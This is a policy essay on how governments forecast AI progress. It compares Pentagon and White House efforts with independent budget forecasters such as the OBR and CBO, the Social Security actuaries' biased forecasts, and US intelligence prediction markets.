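The strongest reason to put senior officials on the committee is that they can act on what they learn. In August 2025, for example, the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, used a memo to move the chief digital and AI officer's organisation under Michael's research office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). An outside panel could only have recommended such a change. If the committee were convinced that AI would soon make a particular kind of cyberattack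 much easier, its members could start moving people and money before the next annual budget.

They can also draw on evidence that outsiders lack. Banks wanted the committee to ask how to detect AI development in secret Chinese data centres, for example from power use, cooling and chip shipments. He also wanted to know how well the United States can predict the capabilities of Chinese models before their release. The department can answer this second question properly only if someone has written down predictions and compared them with the released models, which the law does not require.

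The same officials have a stake in the answers. The department's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. Suppose the Air Force is paying for a custom targeting system and the committee's staff expect commercial models to outperform it by 2029. The Air Force's vice chief would have a reason to dispute the forecast. If the staff also concluded that China was catching up quickly, every service would have a stronger case for more money. Self-interest could therefore make the committee too pessimistic about some technologies and too optimistic about others, so readers would find it hard to correct for the bias.

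In its strategy for accelerating AI, which Kraus quotes, the department has also committed itself to the view that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its users intend. A forecast that advanced systems will be hard to control would make this position difficult to defend, and most of the committee's members work for the defence secretary who adopted it. The department has also arranged for companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

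Defenders of the arrangement can reply that nobody has more to lose from a bad forecast than the armed forces, which could face an enemy they had underestimated. This gives the services a real incentive to be accurate, but they compete for money every year, and the harm from a bad forecast may come many years later.

Another defence is that the committee doesn't need to predict when AGI will arrive. Jim Mitre, who helped to establish the Pentagon's AI office and now works at RAND, takes roughly this position in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). Asked for the most plausible path of AI over five years, he said he didn't know, but that the government should prepare for AGI anyway because it would matter so much. Still, the committee can't set out the funding, staff and infrastructure that AI will require without some view of when the department will need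 them.

### Other assessments in the executive branch

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is the closest American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. Its tests of existing AI models can supply measurements for a forecast but don't produce one on their own. A pending House bill includes a section on the center in its part on standards, testing and evaluation. Writing the center into law would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to abolish or redirect it.

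In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked for about a month's access to advanced models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The period in an earlier draft was 90 days. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 19% in one month and 68% in three, so the shorter period gives officials much less warning. Forecasters could still use early access to test predictions before the public knew the results.

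The order that President Trump signed on 29 September does not appear to add any forecasting task. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* describes it as directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. This could make official forecasts harder to understand, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while under the order the term also covers simple software, such as programs that sort invoices. If the Pentagon adopts the new usage in its January report, it will need another term for the systems that Congress most wanted to know about.

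On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter gives it 120 days to send the president a report on AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's. None of these subjects is explicitly a forecast, but judging the risks would be hard without some view of what AI will soon be able to do.

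The task force may get that view from others. At its first meeting, it decided to ask the president's council of science and technology advisers to evaluate risks in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The task force also plans to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and other problems. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not simply wait for companies to report on their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Independent checks would help forecasters as well as regulators, because companies' claims about unreleased models are among the hardest evidence to verify.

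Michael is also a vice chair of the force, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member. Michael could pass useful information between the force and the Pentagon committee, but agreement between their reports would be weaker evidence than if separate people had reached the same conclusion.

*FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), from the veterans' organisation With Honor, lists a proposal for next year's defence act that might last longer than either report. The proposal would add an assessment of progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. Readers could compare each year's assessment with the last, as long as the department defined AGI and kept the definition the same.

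## Independent economic forecasters as a model for AI

Forecasting a country's budget involves much the same conflict of interest as forecasting AI. A chancellor who wants to cut taxes gains from a forecast of fast growth, because the extra revenue makes the cut look affordable. A technology minister who promotes data centres gains from a forecast of high demand. Several countries have dealt with the conflict over budgets by having a body that ministers can't overrule produce a forecast. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, and the British government set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010.

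### What protects the two offices

The CBO works for Congress and gives it an alternative to the president's forecast. The OBR has a stronger position because the chancellor adopts its forecasts as the government's own. Only Belgium and the Netherlands have comparable bodies that produce the official forecast, according to *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Many other countries' fiscal watchdogs publish a rival forecast.

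| | OBR | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The chancellor appoints the three people in charge, but the Treasury Committee can veto any appointment or dismissal | The leaders of the two chambers of Congress appoint the director for four years, and either chamber can dismiss the director |
| Budget | The Treasury pays | Congress pays |
| Data | Legal right to any government information it reasonably needs, and to explanations of it | Legal power to obtain data directly from federal agencies |
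| Publication | Two five-year forecasts a year, and a yearly report on long-term risks | A yearly budget report, and cost estimates for most bills that committees approve |
| Past errors | The law requires a yearly evaluation | Publishes evaluations of its own forecasts |

MPs can veto the Treasury's nominee, but they can't stop the Treasury from leaving a post empty. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned in December 2025 after outsiders opened its Budget report early, which the OBR attributed to a misconfigured website. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, and the committee approved Jonathan Haskel only in July 2026. Nothing in the committee's account suggests the delay was deliberate, but a government that disliked its forecaster could weaken it by deliberately delaying an appointment.

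The right to data works well because the government already holds most of what a budget forecaster needs, such as tax receipts and benefit claims. But forecasters can't use it to learn about decisions that ministers haven't made. In November 2026 the OBR told MPs that much of the latest Budget was not detailed enough to assess accurately (Brusnahan 2026, *OBR*).

The duty to evaluate past errors also has a weakness, because the OBR evaluates its own forecasts. In HM Treasury's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a member of the House of Lords asked how accurate the government thought the forecasts were. A minister replied that forecasts were the OBR's responsibility and pointed to its yearly review. Still, the OBR publishes its forecasts with dates and numbers, so anyone who distrusts the review can redo it.

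### Whether independence improves forecasts

The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In an economy of £3 trillion, a 1.5% error would be £45 billion. The optimism was greater during booms. It was also greater in countries bound by the euro area's deficit limits, probably because a government that has to promise a small deficit can do so most easily by forecasting one.

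Frankel found no such optimism in Chile's forecasts. Independent panels of experts estimated the long-run price of copper and the economy's trend output, which the budget depended on heavily, and the finance ministry produced the rest of the forecast. One country is weak evidence, but the example is useful because Chile avoided the optimism without moving the whole forecast out of the ministry.

*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that budget forecasts in European Union countries were more accurate and less optimistic where an independent fiscal council existed. This association may not be entirely causal. A government that wants honest forecasts is more likely to create a council, and would probably have made better forecasts even without one. Many European councils also date from the years after the financial crisis, when forecasts could have improved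 because the worst shock was over.

Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) told the Treasury Committee in *The OBR* that independent fiscal institutions help to reduce government borrowing costs. That would save a lot of money, but lenders could charge less because they trust the forecasts, whether or not the forecasts are better.

### The OBR's optimism

The OBR's forecasts have also been too optimistic on average. The IFS, an economic research institute in London, took this as the main lesson of the OBR's review of its record since 2010 in a column. The Bank of England, also independent, had been too optimistic as well. Taking ministers out of forecasting therefore removed only one cause of optimism.

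One of the others is the forecasting model. Castle, Hendry and Martinez, in *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?*, trace the persistent errors to a large model that the Treasury built in the 1970s. When a shock changes the economy's trend, the model keeps pulling the forecast back towards the old one. Suppose that productivity used to grow by 2% a year and now grows by 0.5%. A forecaster who still expects 2% will, after five years, have overestimated output per hour by

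1.02⁵ ÷ 1.005⁵ − 1 ≈ 7.7%

and can make the same mistake again in each new forecast. Castle and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happened after the financial crisis, when the OBR went on expecting productivity growth to return to its earlier rate.

One proposed method relies on the average of the previous two years. Before the pandemic, it predicted productivity substantially better than the OBR did for periods more than about five quarters ahead. This comparison comes from the people proposing the method, so an independent replication would be welcome. Because the method adapts quickly to lasting changes, it may also adapt to temporary ones.

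The OBR's latest revisions hint at the old habit. Boboc (2026), in *Five lessons from the OBR forecasts*, reports that between March and October 2026 the OBR cut its forecast of growth in 2027 from 1.6% to 1%, but lowered the expected size of the economy in 2029 by only about 0.2%. Unless the OBR had also raised its estimate for 2026, it must expect the economy to make up most of the lost growth by 2029.

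The law creates another source of optimism. The OBR has to assume that the government will carry out its published plans. For example, governments have kept announcing that fuel duty will rise with inflation, but according to the IFS column it had not risen since 2010. Governments also usually spend more in later years than they had planned. The OBR's borrowing forecast is therefore partly a projection of what would happen if ministers did what they said, and the resulting errors are not really the OBR's fault. An AI office under the same rule would have to assume that Britain will reach its goal of 6 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030, so its forecast would add nothing to the target.

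Even an unbiased forecast can mislead if the user ignores the size of its errors. According to City AM's *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves’ fiscal rules*, Hughes complained that chancellors leave themselves little headroom compared with a forecasting error of nearly £50 billion. Headroom is the amount by which they expect to meet their own borrowing rules. If errors followed a bell curve with no bias and a standard deviation of £50 billion, a chancellor with £10 billion of headroom would have a 58% chance of meeting the rule and one with £50 billion would have an 84% chance, yet headlines would report both as passing.

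Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, objected that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) presents "just one precise number" that the chancellor is supposed to respond to every six months. *Fortifying the fiscal framework*, a report by the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, makes the more practical suggestion that governments should keep much larger buffers. Even excellent uncertainty ranges from the OBR would make no difference if the chancellor planned around the middle of them.

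The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR's performance and role in December 2025. Its September 2026 report, *Don't shoot the messenger*, rejected calls for fundamental reform of the OBR's position or independence. It recommended an extra ten-year forecast so that governments could show the benefits of investments that take longer than five years to pay off. This forecast would have no bearing on the fiscal rules. The extra forecast is a reasonable response to complaints about short-term thinking, but it won't improve accuracy. If the OBR overestimates productivity growth by the same amount every year, the error after ten years will be about twice as large as after five.

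### How the Social Security actuaries went wrong

The American Social Security actuaries are a more troubling case, because their attempt to resist political pressure seems to have made their forecasts worse. They work inside the Social Security Administration and predict how long the funds that pay state pensions will last. They have made these forecasts since 1942, but the first published systematic comparison with outcomes was *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (Kashin, King and Soneji, 2015).

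They found that the financial forecasts were roughly unbiased until about 2000. After that, the errors grew, and most made the funds look healthier than they turned out to be. The main demographic problem was life expectancy. If pensioners live longer than expected, they collect more benefits, and the funds run out sooner. In 2005 the actuaries predicted that a man aged 65 in 2010 would live another 16.6 years. The true figure was 17.9, and the difference corresponds to about 151,000 extra male beneficiaries.

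All the forecasts from 1982 to 2010 underestimated male life expectancy in 2010. The agency also published low-cost and high-cost scenarios and described outcomes outside them as unlikely. For male life expectancy at 65 in 2010, the range between the two scenarios contained the true value in only one of the 29 forecasts. The forecasts were not independent, because each year's actuaries started from much the same assumptions as the year before, but chance still can't plausibly explain this record.

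Kashin and colleagues considered whether the recession that began in December 2007 caused the forecast errors, because death rates tend to fall slightly when unemployment rises. Unemployment rose by 4.6 percentage points, and earlier studies suggest that each point reduces mortality by about 0.5%. The recession would therefore explain a fall in mortality of about 2.3%, while the forecast errors for 2010 correspond to falls of 5.2% for men and 7.6% for women. The actuaries had also been underestimating life expectancy for years before the recession.

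The three researchers interviewed people at every level of the forecasting process to find the cause, and reported the results in *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015). Social Security had become a bitter political issue, and people who wanted to change the system were pressing the actuaries from several sides. The actuaries "hunkered down" and tried to insulate their forecasts from this pressure, but in doing so they failed to act on evidence that pensioners were living longer. Among 85-year-old men, for example, mortality fell by 0.3% a year in the 1990s and by 2.6% a year in the following decade. Outside technical advisers had repeatedly told the agency to assume that mortality would fall faster.

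The method made it easy to miss such a change. The actuaries used their judgement to choose 210 interrelated long-run rates of decline in mortality, one for each combination of five age groups, two sexes, seven causes of death and three scenarios. Nobody can keep that many judgements consistent by hand, and an actuary who expects the old trend to continue can build that expectation into every one of them. The interviews were confidential, so outsiders can't check the account of the actuaries' motives, but the comparison of forecasts with outcomes doesn't depend on that account.

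Kashin and colleagues also criticised the agency's estimates of how proposed laws would affect the funds. Of 110 such estimates since 2000, 42% were smaller than the average forecasting error. They concluded that debates about these proposals often lacked a sound basis. This is probably too harsh, because an estimate of a policy's effect compares two forecasts, one with the policy and one without. Much of the error may be common to both and cancel out. How much cancels out depends on the policy, and nobody outside the agency could find out because the agency did not release all of its data and methods.

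That secrecy mattered even to the CBO, which made its own forecasts of the funds' solvency but took its demographic inputs from the Social Security actuaries. The CBO's legal independence from the president did not protect it from errors in the actuaries' life tables. Official users of Epoch's database of AI models are similarly exposed to errors in its data, but Epoch lets anyone download the data.

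The Social Security Administration had never published a systematic evaluation of these forecasts, whereas the OBR publishes an evaluation of its forecasts every year. The OBR's forecasts remained too optimistic anyway, so evaluation doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will improve, but it does let readers correct for the remaining bias.

### The complaint that forecasters govern

In *The OBR is throttling Britain's economy* (2026), Louise Haigh, a Labour MP and former cabinet minister, argues that the OBR narrows the choices open to elected governments. She accepts the need for independent forecasts but objects that the OBR gives full credit for spending cuts and very little for reforms that might raise growth. She adds that slow improvements to public services often bring benefits only after the five-year forecast ends.

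Her claim that the office was designed so that only spending cuts count goes too far. The OBR did credit an expansion of free childcare with raising growth, based on IFS research, although the IFS column called that unusual. Liz Truss, a Conservative prime minister, made a similar complaint about tax cuts. If politicians who want lower taxes and politicians who want more public investment both find the OBR too sceptical, its demand for evidence probably does not favour one side. It may still favour policies whose effects are easy to measure.

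In *Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?*, Merlo and Leung (2025) warn that ministers who care mainly about what the OBR can model will propose small, measurable changes and avoid ambitious ones. But they defend giving the forecast to experts. Economists who share a goal, such as keeping debt stable, can reasonably disagree about how fast productivity will grow, and an expert body is well suited to settling that question. Merlo and Leung think politicians and voters should settle disagreements about goals, such as whether the state should redistribute more wealth.

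The usual reply to Haigh is that the OBR has only the power politicians give it. Eaton (2026), in *Don't abolish the OBR*, points out that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced welfare cuts to meet fiscal rules she had chosen, and could have changed the rules or raised taxes instead. When the Treasury Committee published its report, its chair, Meg Hillier, similarly blamed chancellors who leave "razor-thin margins" for making the forecasts so important.

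This reply is correct about the law but understates the practical pressure. Truss's government announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without an OBR forecast, and borrowing costs rose sharply. The missing forecast was only one of the reasons, but later chancellors have had good reason not to do the same. Eaton also suggests that without the OBR, investors would rely on outside bodies such as the IFS. The chancellor would still be constrained, but Parliament would have no say over who ran the forecaster.

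An AI forecaster would probably face less of this criticism at first, because few governments have rules that depend on AI forecasts the way British budgets depend on the OBR. The criticism would grow as the forecaster gained influence. An office that forecast training compute would be answering the kind of technical question Merlo and Leung would leave to experts. If it also judged how much risk society should accept for faster medical research, it would be making a choice that belongs to voters.

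### Proposals for AI

No proposal discussed here would create a full equivalent of the OBR for AI. Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan for government monitoring, for example, would mostly produce measurements, so it resembles a statistics office more than a budget forecaster. Measurement may be the right place to start, because the OBR relies on the Office for National Statistics both for its data on the economy and for the later figures that show whether its forecasts were right. An AI office that did both the measuring and the forecasting would be judging its forecasts against its own measurements.

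A later proposal by Whittlestone and a different co-author would get information from developers before they release a model. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggest that the leading companies voluntarily send the government a report on each major training run. It would cover:

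- the planned amount of compute, the training time, the number and type of chips, and their location
- the model's intended uses and its results on tests, including tests for dangerous abilities
- who carried out those tests and what safeguards were in place

Companies would update the report at several stages. Ideally, the government would receive one version at least a month before training began and another at least a month before release. For a training run of 100 days, the first version would give officials more than four months' notice of the finished model. They could then know how much compute the next large models would use, which outsiders now have to guess. A policy manager and two experts would analyse the reports and advise the rest of government.

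Mulani and Whittlestone recognise that such a regime could discourage companies from running tests that might reveal risks. They suggest assurances about how officials may use the results, and perhaps protection from legal liability. Budget forecasters don't have this problem, because governments need to collect taxes even when the receipts might be embarrassing. Assurances would help with honest companies, but a voluntary regime would still lose its most valuable data if one leading developer withdrew. Mulani and Whittlestone worry that compulsory reporting could reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. A law could reduce that risk by requiring only facts that every developer already records, such as the chips used and the training time, and leaving the rest voluntary.

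Sarma and colleagues focus on checking existing forecasts. They want independent researchers to challenge the main assumptions of influential AI forecasting models, test how much the results change under different ones, and compare predictions with outcomes as they occur. They would divide this work among universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships so that it doesn't depend on one institution. The Social Security case supports dividing the work, because one office had a monopoly on the method and its errors went largely unexamined for years.

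They also recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the future would change if a government made a particular choice. The OBR and the CBO do this whenever they estimate the cost of a policy. For AI, an office might estimate how many models would exceed a compute threshold if the European Commission raised it. Such a forecast can be useful even when the baseline is somewhat wrong, because an error shared by both futures cancels out when they are compared. Its accuracy is harder to check, though, because only one of the two futures happens.

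### Where the comparison breaks down

Economic and AI forecasters differ most in their access to data. If a legislature copied the OBR's right to information word for word, an AI office could demand test results from the AI Security Institute and grid applications from the energy ministry. It could not demand training records from OpenAI or Google, because the OBR's right covers only information that the government holds. Most data centres did not answer a pilot survey by the American EIA, even though the EIA is legally independent. A law for AI forecasting would need to require companies to supply data, as well as protect the forecaster from ministers.

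If the office used confidential company data, its forecasts could reveal some of it. The economy contains millions of firms, so a forecast of national output reveals little about any one of them. But only a few companies train the largest models. If the office knew their plans and published its best estimate of next year's largest training run, rivals could probably work out whose run it was. Publishing wide ranges would protect the companies but hide some of what the office had learned.

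An AI office would also take a long time to establish a record. The number of independent outcomes needed to distinguish a real bias from bad luck is roughly

n ≈ (2 × scatter of the errors ÷ bias)²

where the scatter is the standard deviation of the errors. If the bias is half as large as the scatter, the office needs about 16 outcomes. With one forecast a year, it would have them in the early 2040s. The OBR has only recently passed its sixteenth year, but it started with decades of economic statistics and the Treasury's past forecasts.

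Asking more questions each year helps less than one might expect, because a surprise in AI tends to affect many answers at once. If the errors on k questions have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. If the correlation were 0.1, they would be worth about seven. An office that asked about chip shipments, electricity use and adoption by firms would therefore learn about its own accuracy much faster than one that asked about twenty mathematics tests.

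Changing definitions make forecasts harder to compare in both economics and AI. The OBR switched to a different measure of productivity in 2022, and Castle and colleagues had to follow the definition in force at each date to compare the forecasts fairly. Economists can do this because GDP has a long history and statisticians keep old versions of the data. AI tests saturate too quickly to build up a similar history. An office could still score its old forecasts if it kept running the old tests, but after a few years the results would be of little interest to anyone planning for newer systems.

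The OBR's timetable would also be too slow for some purposes. Sarma and colleagues argue that if very powerful systems could arrive in the late 2020s, governments need indicators they can update continuously, working more like financial traders than traditional technology forecasters. However, British chancellors already revise budget plans worth billions in response to forecast changes far smaller than the usual error, and a ministry that changed its AI policy every month could end up reacting mostly to noise.

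Independent economic forecasters are a much better model for forecasting electricity demand than for forecasting artificial general intelligence. Grid operators have decades of demand data, meters show each year what customers used, and regulators already have legal powers over the utilities. An independent forecaster of data-centre demand could be publicly proven wrong within a year or two and adjust its methods, as the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility is supposed to do, while a forecaster of artificial general intelligence might wait twenty years for its first clear outcome.

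## Does legitimacy matter more than accuracy?

Governments can ignore an accurate forecast, and they can rely for years on one that is wrong. Whether legitimacy matters more than accuracy depends partly on which of these mistakes costs more. A forecast's value is roughly

value = number of decisions it affects × average gain per decision

Legitimacy mainly affects how often officials follow a forecaster, while accuracy mainly affects how much they gain or lose each time. Suppose that officials follow an excellent forecaster in 5 of every 100 decisions and gain £10 million each time, but follow a mediocre one in 50 and gain £2 million each time. They gain £100 million from the mediocre forecaster and £50 million from the excellent one. If following the mediocre forecaster instead lost them £2 million each time, they would lose £100 million because they follow it so often.

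### Three answers

The argument for putting legitimacy first is that an accurate forecast has no effect if nobody accepts it. People who reject a forecast can also delay decisions that depend on it. Another advantage is that users can check whether the procedures were fair on the day a forecast comes out, before they can check its accuracy. However, the research behind the terms salience, credibility and legitimacy treats all three as necessary and does not rank them.

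One argument for putting accuracy first is that a trusted body can do harm when it is wrong. Everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake, and few people produce a separate forecast that could expose the error. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, inherited the Social Security actuaries' errors. Better accuracy could also save a lot of money. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024) quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who notes that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars and values a one-percentage-point improvement in accuracy at tens of billions. His estimate assumes that leaders would have acted on the better forecasts, and people who put legitimacy first doubt that.

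One compromise is to treat legitimacy as a stand-in for accuracy until accuracy can be measured. In 2026 nobody can score a forecast for 2040, but users can see whether the forecaster published its data, disclosed its interests and answered its critics. Similarly, a newly qualified surgeon operates on the strength of her licence, but hospitals also record how her patients fare. On this view, even a forecasting body with fair procedures deserves its authority only if it publishes forecasts specific enough to score and somebody later scores them.

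Evidence from forecasting schemes inside government mostly favours this compromise. It also suggests that officials ignore many forecasts simply because they never asked the questions those forecasts answer.

### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a Policy Analysis Market where people could trade contracts on events in the Middle East. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and traders will pay 60 cents for it, they collectively give the event about a 60% chance. DARPA described the market as "initially a small research program", according to the Los Angeles Times (2003).

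According to Senator Byron Dorgan's speech *DARPA and the Futures Market* (2003), DARPA planned to register traders for its futures market from 1 August and open trading on 1 October, and it hoped eventually to attract 10,000 people. Its website mentioned the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan as possible contracts. Dorgan and another Democratic senator, Ron Wyden, publicised the plan on 28 July, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. By then the project had spent almost $750,000 and stood to receive another $8 million, according to Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003).

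The senators' main objection was moral. "Betting on terrorism is morally wrong," Wyden said, according to The Washington Times (2003). His office pointed out in *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003) that traders would have profited from coups, assassinations and missile attacks. More accurate forecasts would not have answered this objection and might have strengthened it, because a market becomes accurate partly by rewarding people with inside knowledge, who could include the plotters.

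Other objections had little to do with forecasting. The market was part of Total Information Awareness, a surveillance programme that Wyden wanted to close. John Poindexter, a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, oversaw the market. Even the Pentagon's leaders hardly defended it. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told senators "I share your shock", although he praised the office's imagination, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*.

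The cancellation shows that politicians can reject a forecasting scheme before anyone knows how well it works. It doesn't show that legitimacy outweighs proven accuracy, because the market never made a forecast. Dorgan's opposition was also partly about accuracy. He expected the market to fail and called it stupid to think that bets placed over the internet could replace real intelligence.

The economist Robin Hanson, who helped design the market, later studied how the press covered it. According to Econlib (2005), independent raters scored 396 pieces on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable. Coverage was more favourable in longer pieces, later pieces, news reports (compared with opinion columns) and pieces that mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge. Econlib treats these traits as signs that the journalists were well informed. That may be right, but the people with first-hand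 knowledge probably included the market's designers. Later pieces may also have been more favourable because the market's defenders kept writing after its critics had got what they wanted.

### The intelligence agencies' own market

American intelligence agencies opened their own prediction market in 2010, without the features that had caused the scandal. It ran on a classified network, and analysts traded points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on it, but one official they interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market.

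The evidence behind the market's reputation for accuracy is weaker than it seemed. In the main comparison, researchers put 99 questions drawn from intelligence reports to the market. The reports did not give usable numbers, so five analysts who had not written them estimated the probabilities the reports implied. Each analyst also gave a personal forecast before and after reading. The researchers concluded that the market was more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is...*, reanalysed the data using Brier scores, for which lower is better.

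| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| The market | 0.188 |
| The five analysts' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| What the analysts thought the reports implied | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| The analysts' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 |

Five analysts working alone were therefore about as accurate as a market with thousands of members. After reading the reports, they may have been slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. An official who ignored the market and asked a good analyst might have lost very little accuracy.

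Mandel suspects that the analysts read their own opinions into the reports, because their personal forecasts correlated strongly with their readings (0.52). Some correlation was inevitable, since the forecasts and the reports covered the same events. The readings scored no better than answering 50% every time, either because the reports' forecasts were poor or because the analysts couldn't turn vague prose into numbers, and the data can't show which.

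The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also ran a forecasting competition in which members of the public stated probabilities directly. Samotin and colleagues report that the competition's forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but none of their interviewees knew of any attempt to use the forecasts in finished reports.

To find out why, they interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence. They asked how to turn forecasting experiments into permanent programmes and grouped the answers under five barriers, with some answers counting towards more than one.

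| Barrier | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision makers can't act on a probability |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | Few people know how well the forecasts have done |
| Ease of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to learn a new tool |
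| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust methods they don't know |

The counts for bureaucratic politics and perceived efficacy differ by only three people, so the order of the top three means little. The gap between the top three and the other two is too large to be due to chance. The researchers found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so the group was probably more enthusiastic about forecasting than most officials.

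Interviewees hardly mentioned legitimacy directly. Only one said that the forecasts should come from an office the whole government trusted. However, some of what Samotin and colleagues count as bureaucratic politics is about who is entitled to make a forecast. One person called the market disruptive because it gave analysts' views equal weight regardless of rank. Another suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. In an organisation like this, accuracy can even make a forecaster less welcome, because it threatens colleagues with poor records.

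The market closed because no office wanted to run it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that its job was to develop new methods, not to run a permanent service, and the funding ran out in 2020. Several interviewees thought that one senior supporter with a budget could have saved it. If they are right, that person's support would have made more difference than better forecasts or fairer procedures.

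### Questions that nobody asked

The British government also closed its internal forecasting market, according to *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay by a former senior adviser at the Treasury. The adviser blames forecasters more than officials. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, while forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions the officials never asked. If an adviser puts a percentage in a paper for a minister, the minister's private office is likely to send the paper back as too technical.

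The former adviser also thinks that forecasters care too much about accuracy. Decision makers do not care if one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another, as long as neither is wildly wrong. In this view, numbers are useful mainly because they expose disagreement. Two people who both call an event "likely" may discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart, and can then work out why.

This is one person's experience, and the author now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which offers the kind of workshops the essay recommends that funders support. The argument also applies better to decisions ministers reach by discussion than to engineering. Texas planners, for example, use the forecast number itself. If ERCOT's forecast of a 145 GW peak in 2031 were 2% too high, they would plan for almost 3 GW too much demand.

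Forecasting researchers share some of these concerns. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports that Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told a conference in June that researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about rather than from the academic literature. At the same event, Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, said that eminent experts avoid publishing probabilities because they can at best tie with their rivals and will more often lose status by being wrong.

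Tetlock's point is a problem for anyone who plans to trust a forecasting body now and score its accuracy later, because the bodies with the highest standing have the least to gain from publishing forecasts that can be scored. The UN panel described stages of AI progress without dating them, as one would expect from forecasters in that position.

### Track record or fairness

Samotin and colleagues came closest to asking users what makes them trust a forecast. They asked each interviewee what information should accompany a crowd forecast in an intelligence report. Most answers concerned the method. Several people wanted to know who the forecasters were and what they knew, and one asked for their track record. Taken literally, this suggests that users care more about how a forecast was made than about past accuracy. But 12 of the 25 interviewees had also said that forecasts would spread further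 if officials knew more about their value, so the interviews offer some support for both sides.

Sixty per cent of the interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. This would put the forecasts in reports whether or not analysts trusted them, but opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

The interviews and Hanson's study of the press did not concern AI forecasts, and neither was an experiment. In a direct test, researchers would show officials the same forecast, vary whether it came with a good or poor track record and whether the group of forecasters behind it was balanced or one-sided, and compare the officials' decisions. They would need almost 400 people in each group they compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who act on the forecast. Few governments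 have that many senior officials available to take part. Students or members of the public would be easier to recruit, but they would not be answering to a minister or risking their careers.

### Probabilities that nobody can justify

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set a stricter standard of legitimacy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their website, AI as Normal Technology. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction. They argue that a government must be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom, so if it bases a restriction on a probability, the forecaster must be able to justify that probability to a sceptic. Their example of such a restriction is a ban on releasing powerful models that anyone can download, which would heavily burden some companies and users.

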